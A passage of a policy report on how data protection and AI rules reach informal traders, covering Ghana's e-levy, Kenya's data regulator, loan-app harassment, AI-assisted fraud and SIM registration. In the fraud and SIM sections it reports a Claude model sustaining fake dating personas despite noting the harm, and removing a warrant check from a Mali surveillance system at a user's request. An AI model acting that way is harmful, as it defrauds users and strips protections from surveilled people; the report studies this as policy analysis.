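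The levy also exempted payments to merchants who had registered for tax. This gave customers a reason to avoid unregistered stalls, much as VAT gives restaurants a reason to avoid unregistered suppliers.

People avoided the levy by making fewer transfers, splitting payments into smaller ones and, for some users, abandoning mobile money, according to Launch Base Africa, a news site about start-ups. The levy did not apply to cash withdrawals, so a trader could take out 1,000 cedis and carry the notes to her supplier. After the repeal, customers became more inclined to send money by phone instead of cashing out, according to an industry source quoted in News Ghana's *E-Levy Repeal Ends Ghana's Cash Withdrawal Workaround*. Mobile-money companies are not neutral, since they earn fees from transfers and disliked the levy, but monthly transaction data also show a significant drop under the levy.

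The levy raised 1.19 billion cedis (about US$129 million) in 2023, against a target of 1.11 billion, according to Launch Base Africa. At a rate of 1 per cent, that implies about 119 billion cedis of taxed transfers, so many people kept transferring money by phone and paid the levy.

In an August 2024 survey, about four in five Ghanaians opposed keeping the levy, according to Afrobarometer's *Repeal of the electronic transaction levy (e-levy) aligns with Ghanaians' wishes*. Both major parties campaigned to remove it before the December election, according to *Ghana's e-levy* by ICTD, a research centre on tax and development. ICTD also thought the levy's design was complex.

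When people went back to cash to avoid the tax, revenue was lost, and so were records that a lender might have used to judge the trader or the police might have used to trace a fraud. Collecting the same tax from the mobile-money companies' profits would have given nobody a direct reason to use cash, although the companies might have recovered some of it through fees.

### What informal traders already pay

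*The taxed informal economy* (Anyidoho, Gallien and colleagues, 2024) found that informal businesses in Accra pay taxes and fees, such as market tolls, although many have never registered with the national tax authority. This contradicts the assumption, common in arguments for taxing the informal economy, that it currently pays nothing.

*The Taxed Informal Economy* uses data from 2,700 informal enterprises across the Accra metropolitan area and is the first such study representative of a whole city. It was needed because informal businesses already make payments to local governments and pay VAT included in the price of their stock, yet politicians and officials have long regarded them as an "untapped goldmine".

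Payments were highly uneven and depended strongly on how visible a business was to the state. Anyidoho and colleagues infer that who pays depends more on patterns of enforcement than on owners' choices. A woman who sells food from a table beside the main road will pay more often than one who cooks the same food at home to sell, whatever either thinks about tax.

Lower earners also paid a significantly larger share of their earnings, as women did under the flat taxes in Nigerian markets. For example, a toll of 2 cedis a day would take 5 per cent of a stallholder's earnings if they make 40 cedis a day and 1 per cent if they make 200.

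These findings weaken the idea that informal traders have escaped paying the state a share they owe. They also suggest that if a government funded AI oversight through a fee on businesses that use AI, collectors would charge the traders they could already find, on top of their existing tolls.

### Records and charges in AI regulation

AI rules could use written records the way VAT uses invoices, wherever the two sides of a deal want different things on record. A bank that a regulator might fine over a biased credit model wants the provider's test results in writing for its defence. The provider wants a written account of how the bank planned to use the model, in case the bank uses it in other ways. Both would keep these records without inspections, though the Chilean letters suggest that they would grow careless if the regulator never asked to see them.

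Achieng and the maker of her app have no such conflict. She is happy with its ratings, the maker is happy with her business, and neither needs a record of how the app treats her customers. A customer she refuses credit has a reason to want one. As with São Paulo's receipts, that customer could get something for asking, such as a fresh decision or a small payment from the app maker if nobody can explain the refusal. With enough requests, a regulator could see which app was causing trouble without needing a list of stalls. The weakness is that a customer may not know an app was involved, whereas a shopper always knows she has bought something.

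Ecuador's experience suggests that providers might put misleading figures in their reports. If the law required them to count the accounts they closed for fraud, a provider could close many idle accounts and report an impressive number. Figures that an outsider can check, such as complaints passed on by a payment company, would be harder to manipulate. Somebody must also have the power and the staff to act when a provider doesn't reply, as most of the Ecuadorian companies did not.

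Taxes on mobile money show the risk of burdening people for using a service that the state can monitor. Other burdens can carry the same risk. If a government required every user of a hosted chatbot to prove their identity or pay a licence fee, some traders would stop using it and others would switch to tools that no provider can monitor. The regulator could then no longer observe either group.

Brazil's tyre tax is a better model for ordinary uses, because the state deals with the manufacturer and requires nothing of the roadside seller. A duty to test a credit app could work the same way. If testing cost the app's maker 50 million shillings a year and the app had 500,000 users, that would be 100 shillings per user a year. Achieng might pay that through a slightly higher subscription, but she would not have to register, report or show anyone her papers.

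## How data protection law has fared with small and unregistered businesses

Data protection law governs how organisations collect and use information about people, and it is the closest precedent for AI law. A *data controller* decides why and how to use personal data, and is in much the same position as the deployer of an AI system. A *data processor* handles data on a controller's behalf, as an app maker may do for a trader. In Kenya, controllers must already assess the impact of automated decisions that seriously affect people, according to *Data Controllers 360 Degrees Compliance Requirements* (2025), a checklist from the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC).

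Many of these laws are only a few years old, so their record comes from economies that already had mobile money and cheap phones. But unlike a tax authority, a data protection regulator brings in little money, so a finance ministry has less reason to fund a search for small offenders.

### Laws and working authorities in Africa

By April 2026, 44 African countries had a data protection law and 37 had a working authority to enforce it, according to CIPIT's *Data Governance Across Africa* (2026), a dashboard from a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. The dashboard covers 54 countries, so ten have no law and seven have a law but no working authority. Its introduction wrongly lists seven countries without a law and "a further 17" without a working authority. If only seven had no law, the total would be 51 countries, not 54. Seventeen is the total without a working authority,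 including the ten that have no law.

Other counts differ slightly. Yellow Card, a payment technology company, counted 45 laws and 39 authorities, according to WeeTracker's *Africa Data Watchdogs Hand Down Fines, Prison Terms As Enforcement Ramps Up* (2026). The totals also change as countries pass new laws. Tech Economy's *Paradigm Initiative calls out African countries yet to enact data protection laws* reports that Djibouti, the Gambia and Burundi did so between June 2025 and January 2026.

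These figures weaken part of Yilma and Mutung'u's argument against new AI laws. Some countries passed a data protection act and never set up an authority, but about five in six countries with an act now have one. The figures do less to weaken their complaint that authorities lack money, since an authority can count as working without ever having punished anyone. Uganda passed its law in 2019 and secured its first criminal conviction under it in July 2025, when a court jailed a director of a digital lender for using personal data without consent.

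Small businesses have mostly not engaged with data protection authorities. Hogan Lovells' *Overview of data protection laws in Africa*, a law firm's guide, reports that the vast majority of organisations filing notifications with African authorities are multinationals. Smaller organisations often do not know their duties, or think that complying would cost more than a penalty. Those that think so are making the comparison in the deterrence condition, and they are probably right.

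### Who has to register in Kenya

Kenya requires data controllers and processors to register with the Data Commissioner. Kenya Law's *The Data Protection (Registration of Data Controllers and Data Processors) Regulations* (2022) exempts businesses that have both annual turnover below 5 million shillings and fewer than ten employees. The exemption does not cover businesses that process data for any of 12 listed purposes, which include health care, education, financial services, hospitality, transport and running security cameras. The Commissioner's office has told bars, restaurants, dispensaries and schools to register whatever their size, according to IAPP's *Kenya ODPC flags business sectors for required registration*.

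Achieng's flour stall is probably exempt, although a strict official could call her credit sales a financial service. A neighbour who cooks lunches and keeps regular customers' numbers might have to register as a hospitality business. A shopkeeper with a security camera is also on the list of businesses that have to register.

The application form is a larger obstacle than the fee, which is 4,000 shillings for a small business and 2,000 to renew every two years. Applicants must supply a certificate of incorporation or business registration, a tax number certificate, and audited accounts or tax returns as proof of turnover. The office reserves the right to check this information with other institutions. An informal enterprise would therefore have to formalise before it could obey the data protection rules. The owners in Sri Lanka were wrong to think that registering a business would expose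 them to the social security funds, but a Kenyan owner would have some reason to fear that joining the data register would expose them to the tax office.

Some firms do not fit any class in the fee table. The table defines a small business as one with up to 50 employees and a turnover of up to 5 million shillings, and a medium one as having 51 to 99 employees and a turnover of up to 50 million. A workshop with 20 employees and a turnover of 20 million must register but belongs to neither class.

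Anyone in Kenya who must register as a data controller or processor and does not can face a fine of up to 3 million shillings, up to ten years in prison, or both, according to Rödl & Partner's *Registration of Data Controllers and Data Processors in Kenya*. Despite these penalties, the data protection office issued only 5,195 certificates in the first two years, while the companies registry added 105,531 businesses, according to Mwanaspoti's *Data protection*. The report it quotes estimated that at least 90 per cent of the businesses that might have to register had not done so, and small organisations complained of the cost.

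By January 2026 more than 15,000 data controllers and processors had registered in Kenya, according to Dawan Africa's *Kenya's Data Commissioner Highlights Milestones at Annual Data Privacy Conference in Mombasa*. That is equivalent to 0.2 per cent of the 7.4 million small businesses that Kenya had in 2016. The rate among businesses required to register must be much higher, because most of the 7.4 million are small enough to be exempt.

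Businesses that register do not always renew. In August 2026 Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC) published a list of organisations whose certificates had expired and gave them 14 days to renew, according to Capital FM's *ODPC gives data handlers 14 days to renew expired certificates* (2026).

### From a complaint to a penalty

Kenya's data protection regulator finds offenders mainly through complaints. By January 2026 it had received 9,061 complaints. It had issued 357 formal decisions, 134 enforcement notices, 20 penalty notices (about one for every 450 complaints) and 184 orders to compensate a victim, according to allAfrica's *ODPC Issues 184 Compensation Orders to Data Protection Complainants*.

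The gap does not mean that the office ignored the rest, since it turns many complaints away at the start and can settle others without a formal decision. It admitted only 555 of the first 1,030 complaints, according to ODPC (2022). It reported resolving 98.5 per cent of complaints under its previous strategic plan, according to Citizen Digital's *Kenya strengthens data governance with new ODPC strategic plan*.

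The office normally begins by sending an enforcement notice that sets out what the offender must change and allows at least 21 days to do it. If the offender fails to comply, the office can issue a penalty notice for up to 5 million shillings, as CIPIT's *Penalty Notices* explains. Under section 63 of the Act, the limit for a business is 1 per cent of its annual turnover if that is less than 5 million shillings.

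A stall with a turnover of 1 million shillings could therefore owe at most 10,000 shillings. Complying cost the trader in the earlier example the same amount, so compliance would be only just worthwhile even if a fine were certain. The cap protects small traders from ruin, unlike the flat 5-million-shilling fine in Kenya's AI bill, but it also does little to deter them from breaking the law.

The cases with published amounts show whom the regulator has reached:

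| Offender | What it did | Amount (shillings) |
|---|---|---|
| Oppo Kenya, a phone company | Used a person's photo on Instagram without consent | 5,000,000 |
| Roma School | Posted pupils' pictures without their parents' consent | 4,550,000 |
| Mulla Pride, a digital lender | Sent threats to people whose details it had got from others | 2,975,000 |
| Ceres Tech, a digital lender | Made unsolicited promotional calls and sent messages | 2,600,000 |
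| Casa Vera Lounge, a Nairobi nightspot | Posted a customer's picture without consent | 1,850,000 |
| Fair Deal Furniture | Sent marketing messages to a man who had not agreed to them | 250,000 |

Kenya News Agency's *ODPC issues penalty notices totaling Sh 9,375,000* gives the figures for the school, Mulla Pride and the lounge, and Business Daily's *Tighter data privacy rules turn spotlight on digital lenders, CBK* gives the figure for Ceres Tech. Bwana reports in *Furniture firm challenges Sh250,000 fine over unsolicited marketing messages* that Fair Deal is contesting its fine. The High Court has rejected Roma School's and Mulla Pride's challenges to their penalties and ruled for the regulator in the Ceres Tech case.

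In all of these cases the victims could see the offence, such as their own photo on a nightclub's page or a threatening text. People seldom notice that a lender has scored them with a faulty model or that a shop has sold its customer list. An AI regulator that relied on complaints would probably learn of many fake images and unwanted automated calls, but few cases of unfair scoring. To find unfair scoring, it would have to inspect lenders that nobody had complained about.

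The Data Commissioner's practice of awarding compensation is now in doubt. In 2023 a patient at a clinic run by Nutrihealth undressed for an ultrasound and then saw a camera pointing at the examination table. The Data Commissioner ordered the clinic to pay her 1.25 million shillings. In November 2026 the High Court cancelled the award because the Commissioner's office had decided the case without a hearing (Rijo 2026, *Kenyan clinic Nutrihealth wins rehearing of KSh 1.25m CCTV privacy award*). The order to remove the camera still stands.

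The judge also noted that the Act entitles victims to compensation but does not expressly let the Commissioner decide whether they suffered damage. That power comes from a 2021 regulation, and only a separate case can settle whether the regulation is valid. The 184 compensation orders depend on that regulation. The patient's complaint returns to the office in January 2027, more than three and a half years after her appointment.

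Regulators in rich countries can depend on complaints too. In 2025 Ireland's regulator made 13 site visits to organisations, including a sole trader, that had not responded to a complaint or to a request from the person whose data they held, according to Matheson's *DPC Publishes Annual Report for 2025* (2026). One purpose was to find out whether the business still existed, but the regulator at least had an address to visit, which it might not have for an unregistered business.

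### Other thresholds in Nigeria and India

Nigeria decides who must register by how many people's data they handle instead of how much money they make. Its Data Protection Act of 2023 requires registration from controllers and processors "of major importance". A guidance notice of February 2024 applied that term to any that handled the data of more than 200 people in six months, to organisations in listed sectors such as finance, health and education, and to anyone whose trade involves servicing other people's digital storage devices.

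The Nairobi barbershop with 180 regular customers a month would pass 200 people in six months if a few new customers came each month. An unregistered phone-repair stall would qualify however few customers it had. Both could stay off Kenya's register if their turnover was low and they had no security camera.

Nigeria's test tracks the possible harm more closely, since a repairer with a tiny turnover could do a lot of damage with access to hundreds of phones. But it requires the regulator to supervise a huge number of stalls that it has no practical way of finding.

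Nigeria's largest cases involve companies that were easy to find. The news site AlgeriaTech cites a US$220 million fine on Meta, which the competition and consumer agency imposed, not the data protection commission. The commission fined a global social media company US$32.8 million in 2025 and settled later that year, according to Tech In Africa's *AI Regulation in Africa 2026*. It also fined the pay-television group MultiChoice about US$500,000.

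Kenya's Data Commissioner can fine a company at most 5 million shillings (about US$38,500), and Nigeria's fine against Meta was more than 5,000 times that amount. Nigeria also has over 220 million people, a market Meta would be reluctant to leave. Regulators in both countries can locate a company like Meta, but only Nigeria's law allows a fine large enough to matter to it.

India has no general register of controllers. The rules that bring its Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 into effect were published in November 2025. They created an enforcement board immediately and gave businesses until May 2027 to meet the main duties. On that timetable, India will not have an enforcement record to compare for some years.

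India's data protection law lets the government exempt classes of business from some duties, such as giving people notice or access to their data, based on the amount and type of data they handle. The law mentions start-ups as an example but defines them as companies or partnerships that the government has recognised. An unregistered street vendor therefore doesn't qualify as a start-up, though the government could exempt vendors as a separate class. That would be sensible, because the law's maximum penalty of 2.5 billion rupees is meaningless to them.

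### Loan apps and borrowers' phone books

Digital lending is the fullest test so far of data protection law in an informal economy. Lenders approve small loans through an app in minutes, often for people with no payslip or collateral. Suing over a few thousand shillings costs more than it recovers, and many borrowers own little that a court could seize, so some lenders found another way to make people pay.

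When a borrower installed the lending app, it asked for access to the phone's contacts and copied them. If the borrower fell behind, collectors called or messaged those contacts, who might include an employer, a pastor or a mother-in-law. The threat to their reputation worked on borrowers with no savings, when a lawsuit would not have. Savings groups use the same pressure, but their members know each other and have agreed to it, whereas a borrower's contacts had never dealt with the lender.

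The regulator began taking complaints in February 2022, and they arrived immediately. By the end of September it had admitted 555, of which 299 were about digital lenders. In October it began auditing 40 of these lenders, most of them listed only by a brand name such as "Cash Sea" or "Kesloan", with no company named. It gave them until 18 October to produce documents and warned that failing to do so would be an offence.

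Whitepath, a lender with about 150 complaints against it, received an enforcement notice in January 2023 and a penalty notice in April. The complaints alleged that it had taken users' contacts without permission and that its staff had harassed them. Mulla Pride, which ran two loan apps, received a fine in September.

Fines of this size could hardly have changed the business. Outstanding digital loans in Kenya reached 153.8 billion shillings in June 2026, double the figure a year earlier, according to The Rio Times' *Kenya Digital Loan Book Doubles in a Year* (2026). Divided evenly among about 250 licensed lenders, that is about 610 million shillings each, and Mulla Pride's fine would be half of one per cent of that share. A few large lenders probably hold most of the loans, so the fine would weigh more on a small lender, but it would still cost less than giving up a collection method that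 works.

Licensing was the next tool. Parliament had put digital lenders under the Central Bank of Kenya, which began accepting applications in March 2022. allAfrica's *CBK Licenses 25 New Digital Lenders, Pushes Approved Firms to 252* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the bank had received more than 800 applications and licensed 252 lenders, while Kamau's *CBK Urges Kenyans to Report Illegal Loan Apps* (2026) puts the number licensed at 256. Examining each applicant's business model, consumer protection and managers takes time, and after more than four years over 500 applications had not led to a licence.

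Google's app store made the licensing of lenders effective, because a licence requirement alone does not stop unlicensed lenders from offering loans. From the end of January 2023, Google accepted Kenyan loan apps in its Play store only from lenders in the central bank's directory. From May 2023 it also barred personal loan apps in every country from reading users' contacts and photos. Nigeria's consumer agency made a similar arrangement, requiring lenders to have its approval to stay in the store.

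Google stopped loan apps in its store from asking for access to users' contacts, which it could do without proving harassment or collecting a fine. No Kenyan court could have changed the permissions on millions of phones so quickly. Kenya's central bank decided who was fit to lend, and Google could enforce those decisions by refusing to list other lenders' apps.

The store rules have not ended the abuse. Lenders can still get contacts in other ways, such as from third parties, as Mulla Pride did. In a later review, Business Daily counted more than 13 million shillings in fines and damages in a single year over complaints about unwanted contact from companies. It also criticised the data protection office, the communications regulator and the central bank for their silence on rules to limit how much data companies collect.

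Lenders can also distribute their apps outside Google's store. Android phones can install an app from a file, so a lender that Google has removed can send the file by web link or chat group. Borrowers whom licensed lenders have refused are the most likely to accept it. In July 2026 the central bank was still asking the public to report unlicensed loan apps, which leaves the regulator relying on complaints again.

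As a further barrier, Google plans to require the makers of apps installed from outside its store to verify their identity as well, starting in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand in September 2026 and reaching other countries from 2027. It has promised experienced users a way round the check, and fraudulent lenders will no doubt try to talk borrowers through it.

Prosecuting the director is another way to deter a lender whose company has nothing worth seizing, as the 2025 Ugandan conviction shows. A director can close the company and open another, but would still have to serve a prison sentence. The prosecution needed an identifiable director, though, and an app sent through a chat group may not have one.

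### A customer list in a messaging app

Suppose Achieng keeps her shop customers' names, phone numbers and debts in a messaging app. Kenya's Data Protection Act exempts an individual who uses personal data in a "purely household activity", according to Chambers and Partners' *Data Protection & Privacy 2022* (2022). Keeping a shop's debt records is not a household activity, so she is a data controller.

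Businesses below the turnover threshold, like hers, don't have to register but must still comply with Parts IV and VI of the Act. Part IV contains the general duties, such as telling customers what she records and why, keeping those records safe and correcting mistakes. It also gives people a right not to be subject to serious decisions that a machine makes alone, which already covers some of what Kenya's AI bill would add. Part VI limits transfers of data abroad. If the messaging company or the model behind her credit app stores data in another country, she has a compliance problem that she could not fix even if she knew about it.

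In practice, a market trader is safe from enforcement until someone complains about her. If she posted a list of late payers in the market's chat group, doing by hand roughly what the loan apps did, a customer on the list could complain to the data protection office and give it her phone number. Her lack of a postal address might not protect her, because the High Court accepted in the Roma School case that the office could serve a notice electronically, according to a summary by MZIZI Africa. Having few customers might protect her, because the office considers how many people a breach affected when it sets a penalty, as the outgoing Data Commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, explained in allAfrica's *Kassait* (2026).

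If all 184 compensation orders and 20 penalty notices had gone to different small businesses, they would have reached 204 out of 7.4 million, or about one in 36,000. A trader with 40,000 shillings to lose would face an expected loss of roughly one shilling over the whole life of the law. This overstates the risk, since many of the orders went to larger companies. The risk is far higher for a trader who publicly shames a customer, and it is a point in the system's favour that it leaves most harmless stalls alone and occasionally catches one that has hurt somebody.

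Some informal workers handle other people's data for formal organisations. According to ODPC (2026), Kassait has said that community health workers and field agents often work without effective oversight. She blamed the way funders and organisations design programmes and write contracts, not the individuals, and added that training rarely reaches the workers closest to the people whose data is collected. The remedy is to hold the funder or charity responsible for the data on health workers' phones, because it has an address and a budget and can stop paying careless partners.

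### Whether the data protection authority should also regulate AI

Kenya's AI bill would create a separate Commissioner instead of giving the job to the data protection office, which has already issued guidance on AI and plans supervised trials of AI systems.

The best reason to have the existing data protection office handle AI complaints is that a new office would take years to set up. Kenya's Data Protection Act came into force in November 2019, the office opened a year later, and it sent Oppo the notice that led to a penalty in November 2022. A new AI office would probably need as long, and the experience of Ghana and Indonesia suggests it might not open at all. The data protection office also has regional branches and desks in the government's Huduma service centres, where a trader's customer can complain in person. That customer should not have to work out whether an unfair refusal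 of credit was a data problem or an AI problem.

The jobs of a data commissioner and an AI commissioner overlap a good deal. If they had separate offices, a bank that used a model to score borrowers would have to submit similar assessments to both. Kassait has also asked whether companies disclose that they will reuse people's data to train AI, which is a question for both commissioners.

The office is already short of money. Its current five-year plan has a projected funding gap of 3.7 billion shillings, according to The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper. In 2022, loan apps accounted for more than half of the cases it admitted. If Parliament made the office responsible for AI without adding staff, employees would have to divide their time between complaints about fake images and complaints about debt collectors, and systematic inspection of lenders' models would probably come last.

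Regulating AI also takes different expertise from enforcing data protection law. A data protection officer checks whether a lender had a lawful reason to use someone's records, but even if it did, its model may underrate women who run market stalls. Some AI harms involve no personal data. If a chatbot gives a farmer the wrong pesticide dose, the error breaks no privacy rule, and an agriculture or medicines regulator is better able to judge the advice.

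The Nutrihealth ruling applies to either design. A minister might extend the data office's remit to AI through regulations, which are quicker than a new act, but any penalty on a bank or an AI provider could then be challenged on the same grounds as the compensation orders. The powers to demand test results, order changes and award damages need to be in the statute itself.

A country with Kenya's budget would do better to have its existing data protection office handle complaints about AI and personal data, with new money and express powers, and to leave the testing of medical, farming and lending systems to the regulators that already license those trades. The office could also take on any AI providers that no other regulator supervises. Data Commissioner Kassait is leaving after six years, and Kihaki reports in *Data Commissioner nominee pledges tougher privacy enforcement, proposes camera-free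 church zones* that the nominee to replace her, Lydia Sitienei Chelagat, has promised tougher enforcement. The office will need inspectors as well as complaints to keep that promise on AI.

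## Where AI misuse by unregistered people can be stopped

Most of the offenders that Kenya's data regulator has fined had a company name or physical premises. Suppose instead that a man in a rented room uses an AI tool to copy the voice of Achieng's brother from an online video. From an unfamiliar number, he sends Achieng a recording in which her brother seems to say he is in hospital and needs 20,000 shillings. She pays into the mobile-money account the man names, and a few minutes later somebody withdraws the cash at a kiosk across town.

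The man has no business and no licence to lose. But he needed a model that could copy a voice, an account to use it with, a messaging service, a phone line, a payment account and someone to hand over the cash, and each supplier could have refused him.

### How much AI-assisted fraud there is

The fullest recent figures for Africa come from INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026), which draws on a survey of authorities in 36 countries. Reported losses from cybercrime rose from US$192 million in 2024 to US$484 million in 2025, and the number of identified victims rose from 35,000 to 87,000. The average loss stayed at about US$5,500, so the increase came from more identified victims. This would happen if AI made it easier to approach people, but also if more victims went to the police. The figures cover all cybercrime, including attacks on companies' computers.

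INTERPOL also states that 55 per cent of cybercrime cases in 2025 involved AI, but this is probably a misreading of its own survey. The figure combines the 47 per cent who answered "occasionally" and the 8 per cent who answered "frequently", so it seems to count countries that see AI at least occasionally. Mobile-money fraud is better established, since 97 per cent of the responding countries reported it, though it long predates voice cloning. The evidence on AI specifically is mostly individual cases. In Uganda, a fake video of a prominent public figure promoted an investment scheme that took more than US$2 million before the authorities intervened.

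The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that losses from scams in East and Southeast Asia were between US$18 billion and US$37 billion in 2023. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much of that depended on AI.

Fake sexual images are harder to count, because many victims tell no one. Based on a survey of children, UNICEF reported in February 2026 that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes in the past year. INTERPOL's figure of 600,000 detections of "sextortion" (blackmail with intimate images) in Africa is a poor measure of this problem, because most were mass e-mails sent through a network of infected computers, and the sender of such an e-mail usually has no image.

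### The model and the account

The provider of a hosted model can refuse a request or close the account that sent it. Refusal works best when the request itself looks suspicious, but many do not. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria and used ChatGPT mainly for simple tasks such as translation. A message that says "I miss you, when can we talk?" is harmless in almost every conversation, so a request to translate it would rarely look suspicious.

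The clearest example, from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), is a studio based in China that used Anthropic's Claude models to run more than 4,700 invented people on over 20 dating apps, where users paid to keep chatting. In two weeks in April 2026, these characters sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. The instructions to the model looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and the model stayed in character in almost every exchange that Anthropic sampled. In a few, the model noted the harm in its written reasoning but still sent the reply.

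Anthropic could recognise the fraud only by looking across accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how a lead from WhatsApp prompted the company to investigate, and then close, a Cambodian network that ran romance, investment and gambling scams and impersonated the police. Messaging services receive complaints from victims and AI providers seldom do, so together the two companies could find scams that neither would have found alone.

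Closing accounts interrupts a fraud more often than it ends one. OpenAI reports that large scam centres usually try to start again with some details changed. Criminals also use several providers at once. The dating studio used one company's model for conversation, another's for suggested replies and a third for pictures. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that misuse is seldom limited to one platform. A ban by one provider may delay such a group by only an afternoon.

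Hosted models also help the people whom fraudsters target. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to run them. The company has an interest in that comparison and has not shown how many people avoided a loss. Achieng could ask a chatbot whether the hospital message looked genuine, and a rule that made chatbots hard for her to use would take away that option.

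### Eleven million closed accounts

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it closes in each six-month period (Anthropic, 2025; Anthropic, 2026, January and July updates).

| Period | Accounts closed | Appeals | Decisions reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
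| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The number of account closures rose more than sixteenfold in a year, but this does not show a similar rise in fraud. Anthropic does not break the total down by type of harm or by country. The 2026 figures include people who broke the terms of service or used Claude from a country where the company does not offer it, while the 2025 page lists only breaches of the usage policy. One customer can also hold many accounts. Anthropic says people connected with the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts in a single group.

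The rising share of successful appeals is a bad sign for honest users. If Anthropic had made mistakes at the same rate among people who did not appeal, it would have wrongly closed about 1.2 million accounts in six months. The true number is probably lower, because people who have done nothing wrong are more likely to appeal. But only 3.5 per cent of closures led to an appeal, and a trader who relies on a free account and writes little English may give up without appealing.

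The companies' case studies have different limits. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable ones it found. For a separate study of malicious hacking, it chose 832 banned accounts because it knew enough about them to analyse their methods. This selection makes sense for an investigator, but it can't show how common misuse is or how much of it Anthropic missed. OpenAI did not know how much money the Cambodian network had taken. Neither company knows whether the people it banned gave up fraud or opened accounts elsewhere, which is what a government would most want to know before relying on providers to prevent crime.

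### Warnings and labels

A messaging service can see that a new number is writing to hundreds of strangers, even if it can't read the messages. WhatsApp removed 6.8 million accounts linked to scammers in the first half of 2025, according to BBC's *WhatsApp deletes over 6.8m accounts linked to scams, Meta says*. Its parent company, Meta, also removed 10.9 million Facebook and Instagram accounts linked to scam centres and more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *Meta and 11 Countries Dismantle Southeast Asian Scam Network* (2026). The same report describes a joint operation that closed 150,000 accounts and led to 21 arrests. That is more than 7,000 accounts for each arrest, and scammers can replace accounts cheaply.

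Warnings may do more for Achieng than closures, because they can work on the first message from a new number. Meta has introduced alerts about suspicious accounts and lets Messenger users submit a conversation with a new contact for an AI system to check. Neither measure requires knowing the sender's name. Meta's removal figures do not show how many people heed the alerts.

India has tried to make synthetic media recognisable. Under rules in force since 20 February 2026, services that let people create realistic synthetic images, audio or video must label the results prominently and embed information about their origin. Large social media platforms must ask users to declare synthetic uploads and check the declarations by technical means. Platforms have three hours to remove unlawful material after an order from a court or the government, down from 36.

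Informal users can follow these rules easily. A street vendor in Delhi who posts an AI-made advert ticks a box, and the platform labels the advert. But a fraudster will not tick the box. A label on a video can disappear when someone films the screen, and a phone call with a cloned voice cannot show a visible label. People who get used to labels may also trust whatever lacks one.

Removing unlawful material quickly is more valuable, particularly for fake sexual images. The harm grows with each person who sees the image, and a platform can take it down without finding whoever made it. But a three-hour limit also gives platforms a reason to delete lawful posts when in doubt, so users need a way to appeal.

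### Registering SIM cards

Governments have gone furthest in attaching names to informal users through their phone lines. SIM registration rules require customers to prove their identity before a prepaid card will work. *Mandatory ‘real name’ registration by prepaid SIM card users*, from the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, counted around 90 countries with such a rule some years ago, and the number has since passed 150. No AI register is likely to include as many market traders, so the results of SIM registration are a good test of what identity checks can achieve.

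Governments usually say that SIM registration will reduce crime, but GSMA (2016) found no evidence that it had. The United Kingdom, the Czech Republic, Romania and New Zealand considered requiring it and decided against it. GSMA represents mobile operators, which pay for registration and lose customers because of it, so GSMA has reason to be critical. But the law journal article *Missed Connections* also finds that governments have offered no empirical support for their claim, and that some case studies suggest the opposite.

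Mexico, the usual example, introduced a SIM card register in 2009 and repealed it three years later. Extortion rose by 40 per cent in that time, according to *From anonymity to accountability*, a blog post by the telecoms software company Cerillion, and criminals reportedly used up to 18 SIM cards in a single scheme. Crime in Mexico was getting worse for other reasons, so the increase does not show that registration caused extortion, but it does make it hard to argue that the register prevented much of it. The government began another register in January 2026, this time tied to national identity codes.

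Nigeria went further in December 2020, when it began linking each line to a national identity number and stopped new SIM registrations until April 2021. By then 51 million people, about a quarter of the population, had an identity number, according to Biometric Update's *New SIM card registrations with biometric ID number resume in Nigeria*. Close to 12 million lines were still unlinked in September 2023. At the final deadline in February 2024, one operator, MTN, blocked 4.2 million lines. Biometric Update's *SIMS not registered, verified with digital IDs in Nigeria blocked* reports that some of the customers seemed to have submitted their numbers, but the identity commission had failed to verify them.

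INTERPOL says the Nigerian link significantly reduced fraud in 2024, after which fraud shifted to Cameroon, Mali and Tanzania. That would be the best evidence for registration anywhere, but its support is thin. INTERPOL's source for the reduction is a newspaper story whose headline is about the 59.7 million phone lines the policy removed, and removing lines does not show that fraud fell. Security agencies also had trouble using the data to find criminals, as the title of Biometric Update's *Nigeria struggles to utilize biometric SIM registration to ID criminals* indicates.

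The evidence from Tanzania is no stronger. INTERPOL attributes a 19 per cent drop in attempted fraud there to stricter SIM registration, but it cites a newspaper story whose headline credits better awareness and reporting. Elsewhere in the same publication, INTERPOL lists Tanzania among the countries to which fraud had moved.

A register records who signed up for a SIM card, which may not be the person holding it. Privacy International's *SIM Card Registration* reports that registration in Pakistan led to a black market in unregistered cards and more identity fraud. In Kenya, where registration is also compulsory, INTERPOL counted more than 123,000 fraudulent SIM cards in 2025. Fraudsters used many of them for *SIM swaps*, persuading an operator to move a victim's number to a new card and then emptying the victim's mobile wallet. They stole about US$3.8 million. Registration did not prevent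 the thefts because the weak point was the operator's check on who was asking for the replacement card.

The people registration shuts out are often poor. Around a billion people may have no formal identification, and women and girls are particularly affected, according to TeleGeography's *Liberty vs Security*. GSMA's *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIMs* also lists refugees among those at risk. If Achieng lost her line, she would lose her customers' calls and her mobile-money account at once.

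A register of phone users also gives the state a tool for watching them. Anthropic reports that a subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national networks and matches people against the national biometric registry. It can recognise a speaker's voice across different SIM cards and flags people who use encryption. At the subscriber's request, Claude removed the step that required a warrant before the system wrote a dossier on a phone number. Human Rights Watch has documented the detention and abduction of journalists and opposition figures by Mali's security services.

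Countries that already have SIM registers will probably keep them, and they can still help an investigator who has a court order and a number to trace. Requiring similar registration for chatbot accounts would be a mistake, because it would exclude people who lack documents, and a fraudster could borrow or buy an account much as others now buy a SIM card.

### Payment and cash-out

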